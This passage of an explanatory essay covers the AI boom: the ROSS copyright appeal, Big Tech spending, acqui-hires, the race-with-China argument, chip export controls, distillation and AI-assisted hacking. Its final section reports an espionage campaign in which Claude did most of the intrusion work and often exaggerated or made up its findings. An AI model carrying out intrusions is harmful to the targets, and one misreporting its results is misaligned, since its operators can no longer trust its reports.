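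The first American appeals court to rule on AI training took a stricter view, in a case that started before the boom. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to sell lawyers a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 sets of practice questions and answers using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026 that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because it served a very similar purpose and ROSS meant to compete directly.

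Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that ROSS tried a broader defence in March, telling the judges that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. The judges treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case.

The ruling may not apply to chatbots, since ROSS's program only returned passages from existing court opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes involve relatively little creativity and that ROSS competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with theirs. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues the opposite for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content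 Fight*, copyright lawyers expected other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately.

ROSS closed in early 2021, blaming the expense of the lawsuit, more than five years before the answer came. The District Court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Anthropic copied more than seven million books and survived, largely because it had become rich enough to settle.

### Chips, power and sites

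By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Much of the money will therefore be spent slowly, but the companies have promised it whether or not demand appears.

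Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also kept raising their plans for immediate spending. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. In April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that they planned to spend $650 billion that year. By October, the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* added up to as much as $740 billion.

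The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. They can still report a profit, because accountants spread the price of a building or a chip over the years it is used. But they have to draw on savings or borrow to keep building, and they have less room for error if sales disappoint.

Companies also signed long contracts for things they feared would run short. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years so that its owner would restart it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which analysts put at around 40 percent of world output. Such contracts secure a company's supply and leave less for everyone else. Lieberman and Montgomery list acquiring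 scarce assets early as one source of first-mover advantage, and it may be a better reason to hurry than being first to sell a product.

Executives have openly acknowledged that they might waste money. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, said in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being too slow would be worse.

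A company can sensibly build a data centre even if it thinks the boom will probably disappoint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company would lose 70 if demand never comes, after selling what it can, and earn 300 if demand does come. Building pays on average when 300p is greater than 70(1 − p), where p is the probability of high demand. That is true for any p above about 0.19. But part of the 300 may come from customers won from rivals. If five companies all build for the same customers, most of them will earn much less, as happened to the fibre carriers.

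The AI boom differs from the fibre boom in two important ways. The carriers borrowed heavily against traffic that did not exist, while the AI builders began with large profits from advertising, shopping and software, so they could survive the kind of mistake that ruined WorldCom. But fibre laid in 2000 was still useful decades later, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within several years, so a buyer who picked up a failed data centre cheaply would get less for the money.

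Elon Musk's company xAI saved time by generating electricity on site. In 2024 it turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus in 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted as many as 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, and xAI had no air pollution permit for any of them.

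xAI and local officials said that the turbines were temporary and needed no permit, because the rules exempted portable machines that stayed in one place for less than a year. The law centre, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, replied that such a large source of pollution needed a permit before it started running. The site is near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air, and turbines of this kind release nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument for the exemption in a new rule on turbines.

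By then Colossus had been running for well over a year. xAI had promised to rely more on the grid and to fit pollution controls, and supporters pointed to the investment and tax revenue it brought to Memphis. The unclear rule gave xAI the kind of cover that Altman found in land grabs between states, while people living nearby breathed dirtier air.

### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

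In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot start-up Inflection, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its technology. Inflection continued under new managers and turned to serving businesses. Other large companies soon made similar deals.

| Date | Company | Start-up | Reported payment | Leaders hired |
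|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan |
| June 2024 | Amazon | Adept | $330 million | David Luan |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross |

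Microsoft may have felt some urgency to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Four months before the Inflection deal, OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which exposed how much Microsoft relied on a partner it did not control. Hiring Inflection's experienced team gave Microsoft the beginnings of an alternative.

The form of the deals also saved time. American law requires companies to report large acquisitions and usually wait 30 days before completing them, and an investigation can take a year. In 2024 companies generally had to report acquisitions above $119.5 million, well below any payment in the table. But hiring people is not an acquisition, and neither, generally, is a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the start-up free to license the same technology to others. A buyer could therefore get most of what it wanted from a start-up within days and argue that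 there had been no merger.

In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger, because it had taken over Inflection's team together with its know-how. The regulator cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also thought the deal was a kind of merger, but it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection's sales were too small. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals. Germany's competition office found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to review the deal.

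American authorities investigated more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly began investigating in 2024 whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid review, and the Justice Department later looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine such deals more generally. Companies could learn from the European decisions that regulators might call these deals mergers but still allow them.

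The companies say that skilled people may work where they like and that a start-up without the money to train large models needs some way out. This argument was plausible for Inflection, whose chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT and whose investors reportedly recovered slightly more than they put in. The argument is harder to believe for Windsurf, a popular tool for programmers that OpenAI had been planning to buy for about $3 billion. Google's payment went mainly to investors and the people Google hired. Many other employees expected to get nothing until, a few days later, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

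The loss to competition is hard to measure because nobody knows which of these start-ups would have grown. In the Microsoft case of 2001, the appeals court did not require the government to prove that Netscape would have become a serious threat. A merger authority, however, has to predict whether a start-up would grow, and a young company with few customers nearly always looks unimportant.

### The race with China as an argument

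The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". Scale prepares training data and had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Five months after the advertisement, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale and hired Wang.

In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, Lu, Snell and Hashim, trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Lu set out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The article begins in 2017, when China announced it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials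 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Defence companies made similar appeals, warning about China, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, won an agreement that allows up to $10 billion in orders but replaced many of its existing contracts. The warnings may not have caused these gains, since AI was improving quickly and the Pentagon would probably have bought more of it anyway.

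The clearest use of the argument against regulation came in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe dangers before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, so how much the warning about China contributed is unclear. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

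OpenAI cited competition with China in support of almost everything it asked for in its 2025 advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document, including in requests for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Altman told the Senate that May that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) groups with several remarks from both parties about beating China. The paper argues that the image of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home.

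Companies have also put money into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that it says would help China get ahead. Meta started two super PACs focused on state politics. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

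The industry got much, but not all, of what it asked for. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI for the government. But that same month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Transformer acknowledges that many people who talk about the race believe in it. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes two who do not run AI companies. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, wants the United States to keep a decisive lead, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who heads a policy institute, told Congress that the stakes "could not be higher". In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, discusses why America needs an advantage over China. He worked on the same question at the White House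 before joining the company, so his job at Anthropic is unlikely to explain his belief. Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, which an executive said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

A sincere belief can still serve the interests of the people who hold it, as it did for the American officers who overestimated Soviet missiles. Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the race with China when they argue about export controls on chips, and each has reached the conclusion that suits its business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models and does not sell chips, wants tight controls. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

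Chinese companies are real commercial competitors. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, but that American models kept a clear lead, with China's best several months or more behind. The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less computing power than their American rivals. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith concludes that the American lead is worth protecting and will not last without the right policies.

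Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly disputes the stronger claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI first and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state and keep that position. There is little public evidence for this claim. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious national attempt would probably require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

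A government could hide such a project, as Stalin and Truman both did with the bomb, so published plans cannot rule one out. But Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. Lu's article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two of the research groups that the article says shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race. Lu discloses this connection and still criticises the belief.

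Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant pointed out that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

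## How governments have used the AI boom, 2022–2026

The US government had started acting on the idea of a race almost three years before the Action Plan. On 7 October 2022, less than two months before the release of ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

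The controls on advanced chips resemble Groves's purchases of uranium in the 1940s, since both were attempts to prolong a lead by keeping a scarce input from a rival. Groves overestimated how scarce uranium was. Advanced chips are easier to withhold because only a few companies can make them, and those companies depend on American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

### Stockpiling before each tightening

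The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data a third more slowly. Buyers could guess that the A800 would not stay available. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October the Commerce Department restricted the A800 too. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the new version of the rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in the restricted countries.

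Chinese companies bought machines and memory in the same way. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the equipment that prints circuits onto chips. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, as new Dutch export limits approached. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei and others were hoarding high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports of this memory four months later. According to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rule. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April.

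In each case Washington had given buyers time to stock up. A company that expects a ban in a year can order two years' supply now and postpone the ban's effect by a year. AI chips become outdated quickly, but a machine for making them can work for decades, so the equipment China bought in 2023 may weaken the controls for longer than the chips did.

### Rare earths and the retreat from the controls

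China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and other products. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week.

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, three months after stopping the sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the chips were part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so the magnets were probably not the only reason.

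China went much further on 9 October 2025, adding five more metals to its controls and requiring licences for foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but at the end of the month he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that each side would suspend its newest controls for a year, though China kept the April licences.

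Few moves of the period gained a government as much, for as little, as China's restrictions on rare earths. China's leverage will probably shrink, because rare earths are fairly common in the ground and other countries mostly lack refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The timing of China's restrictions looks more like retaliation, since both rounds followed an American move within days, though Beijing also had a reason to use its leverage before it shrank.

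Trump loosened the chip controls again that December, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge them case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and sellers to list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places (Federal Register, 2026).

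Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said in a BIS (2026) announcement that chip sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, which makes it harder for Huawei to win customers. Microsoft's hold on personal computers similarly depended on programmers writing software for Windows.

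The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, opposed the sales. It calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029, and that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. This seems the better argument for now, because a country so short of chips will probably buy both Nvidia's and Huawei's.

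Actual sales were small. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At roughly $30,000 per chip, those sales amount to about 80,000 chips.

### Chips that China rents

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them legally. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had reached China. Others rented chips in foreign data centres, which the rules did not forbid. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that China would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

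On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict the renting of chips in foreign data centres. These data centres must now identify their users if they serve companies from China and other restricted countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on.

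CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule without the usual notice-and-comment period, which gave buyers less time to stockpile. But companies have 90 days to get licences, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that shipments already on their way may arrive until 21 December.

Lutnick's Commerce Department waited some time before restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the trade truce restrained the United States as well as China.

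### How large is the American lead?

The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of a large Chinese data centre's computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite photographs of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat, and so how much electric power, each building could handle. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips the buildings probably hold. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

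Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre that SpaceX acquired with xAI, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei Horinger. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028.

One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and China rents enough chips abroad to fill about twelve sites the size of Horinger. But the gap between the American and Chinese chip industries is just as wide. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A separate Epoch AI analysis identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold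 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

The gap in models is much smaller, though estimates vary. The table uses two averages from Epoch AI and a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). It also includes the Stanford AI Index figures reported in Caixin Global (2026), the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and the Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.

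| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and American models, September 2026 | 4 months |
| Caixin Global | Top models of each country, April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
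| China Daily | Top models of each country, October 2026 | About 3 percent |

The percentages make the race look almost level, but they depend heavily on the test. Two models can score nearly the same on easy questions and still differ greatly on harder ones. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2 percent in a hacking test, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. That comparison is also uncertain, because CAISI estimated Kimi's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

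### Learning from American models

American officials think distillation is a large part of the reason China is only slightly behind in models despite being far behind in chips. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which takes far less computing than discovering good answers from scratch.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

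Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). American companies are also poorly placed to object to copying in general, because they trained their own models on millions of books without asking the writers.

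People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to The Decoder, Kimi's poor hacking score supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. That would make sense if Anthropic's safeguards had kept hacking skills out of the answers Moonshot collected, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking. The volumes also differ widely between companies. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which seems too few to account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

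Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) points out that in November Washington and the American labs acted simultaneously against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and it estimates the American lead at nine months. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be clear that access to American technology mattered, but it will be very hard to tell which of the three kinds of access mattered.

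### What Beijing wants from AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that Beijing was racing to AGI, partly because its main AI strategy never mentions AGI. But the Five-Year Plan that China published in March 2026 proposes to "explore" the development of AGI and the building of extremely large computing clusters, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the plan. The economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, and also notes its military language about winning the strategic initiative.

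Even so, most of the plan is about using AI in factories, science, public services and government. Chorzempa says Chinese companies are usually seen as fast followers, which let others find out what works and then spread it cheaply, although he also sees striking similarities between the plan and America's. Johanna Costigan, who edited the collection with Graham Webster, calls Beijing's signals on AGI "tellingly sparse". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes efforts to get more work out of existing chips and to stop local officials from spending money on data centres that nobody needs.

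Beijing's chip policy also suggests that it does not expect AGI to decide the balance of power within two years. To help domestic suppliers, regulators told large Chinese companies in September 2025 to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. A government that expected AGI that soon would probably have taken every chip it could get. Chinese executives also sounded cautious in eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), though they might have said the same whatever they believed.

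The evidence therefore favours the view that the aim is adoption and fast following. But a country whose models are only months behind could change its aim quickly, and the word "explore" allows for that. The shortage of computing power would limit such a change more than any plan would.

### The push for speed in Washington

The American government has been much more explicit about wanting to move fast. In an AI strategy for the Pentagon issued in January 2026, Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk to the military than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he gave officials power to waive internal rules that stood in the way.

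There is a reasonable case for the 30 days. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a six-month approval process would use up most of the American lead before any soldier benefited from it. Pichai made a similar argument about data centres, where a mistake would mostly lose money. But a newer model is worth having only if it works, and a military that deploys a faulty one could kill the wrong people and might not notice the fault until a crisis. The strategy also assumes that the lead matters most now, although nobody has measured how much a few months' advantage in models adds to military strength.

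The following month Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The government was willing to lose a leading supplier rather than accept limits on how it used AI, which fits poorly with a policy of getting the best models quickly.

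By autumn the White House was also asking companies for more caution. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

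The White House announced the auditor deadline on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to meet it. That deadline also falls a month before the one for the standards, so at first the auditors may not know what to check. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a date risks little beyond displeasing the White House. Still, the accord shows that a government in a hurry can accept some checks, at least when they don't delay a release.

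### The Gulf states

Smaller countries found an opportunity in the American argument over who should get chips. In its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended chip export controls to most of the world from May 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe exceptions for 18 allies and partners, which did not include the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Trump visited both countries the same week.

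The Emirates secured plans for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let them import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Saudi Arabia's new AI company, Humain, arranged to buy an initial 18,000. Both governments had money and cheap energy to offer, and the Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Both could also turn to Huawei if Washington refused to allow the chip sales, although G42, the main Emirati AI company, had earlier removed Chinese equipment to satisfy American officials.

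The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. The Commerce Department did not approve exports to G42 and Humain until November 2025, when it allowed up to 35,000 advanced chips for each company. American critics feared that Chinese companies would get access to the chips, while supporters thought it better for the Gulf to build on American technology than on Chinese. The bargain looks sensible for the Gulf states whichever side is right, since the US president wanted deals and no rule prevented him from making them.

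Trump's decision not to enforce the rule may have helped Chinese buyers too. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) said in May 2026 guidance that such sales had needed licences all along, under a requirement that predated the unenforced rule.

### Which moves needed a window?

Governments would probably have done much of what they have done for AI even if they had not thought the opportunity would soon pass. China's drive to make its own chips dates from about 2014. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme, which puts data centres in inland regions with plentiful energy, began before ChatGPT. Hanso (2025) describes a target for raising the country's total computing capacity, the kind of goal that governments also set for railways. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn,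 Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against 56 in the United States, but these data centres serve video, shopping and office work as well as AI.

Dates help to separate the two kinds of policy. Chinese companies bought chips and machines months before they needed them because they expected a ban. This stockpiling is the clearest case of a response to a window. The Pentagon's 30-day target makes little sense unless a few months' lead is valuable and temporary. The Gulf states had wanted for years to depend less on oil, so the window explains only why they made their deals in May 2025.

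The American chip controls are harder to classify. Washington had been restricting Huawei since 2019, and it has long kept military technology from rivals without expecting any sudden change in power. Sullivan's speech suggests a newer belief that the lead in computing would have growing effects and that the United States should not let a rival follow a few steps behind. But a government that fully believed this would probably not have let Nvidia sell H200s to China three years later in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Trump's officials either thought the window less important than Biden's officials had, or gave more weight to magnets, trade and Nvidia's sales.

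## AI-assisted hacking and the race to repair software, 2025–2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, but gives no evidence that outsiders could check. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets.

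People chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, a stage of an intrusion took Claude up to four hours and its human operator no more than ten minutes. At that rate, one person could keep 24 such stages going at once. In practice, operators saved less time than that because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so they had to check its results.

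The group mostly used security tools that anyone can download. Claude gave it extra labour more than new techniques, but labour had been one of the main limits on hacking. Iran's hackers lacked the months they needed to prepare in 2026, and an AI that works for hours on a few minutes' instruction could shorten such preparation. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, so the number of similar campaigns is unknown.

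### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as able to beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

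Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability before long, perhaps including some who would not care who used it, so it gave defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it offered Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

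Sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating, since calling its product dangerous also advertised it. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests, and that no disaster had followed its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 3 and 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had used scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos than the one the partners received, and some of the tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

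Britain's AI Security Institute also found an improvement in its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

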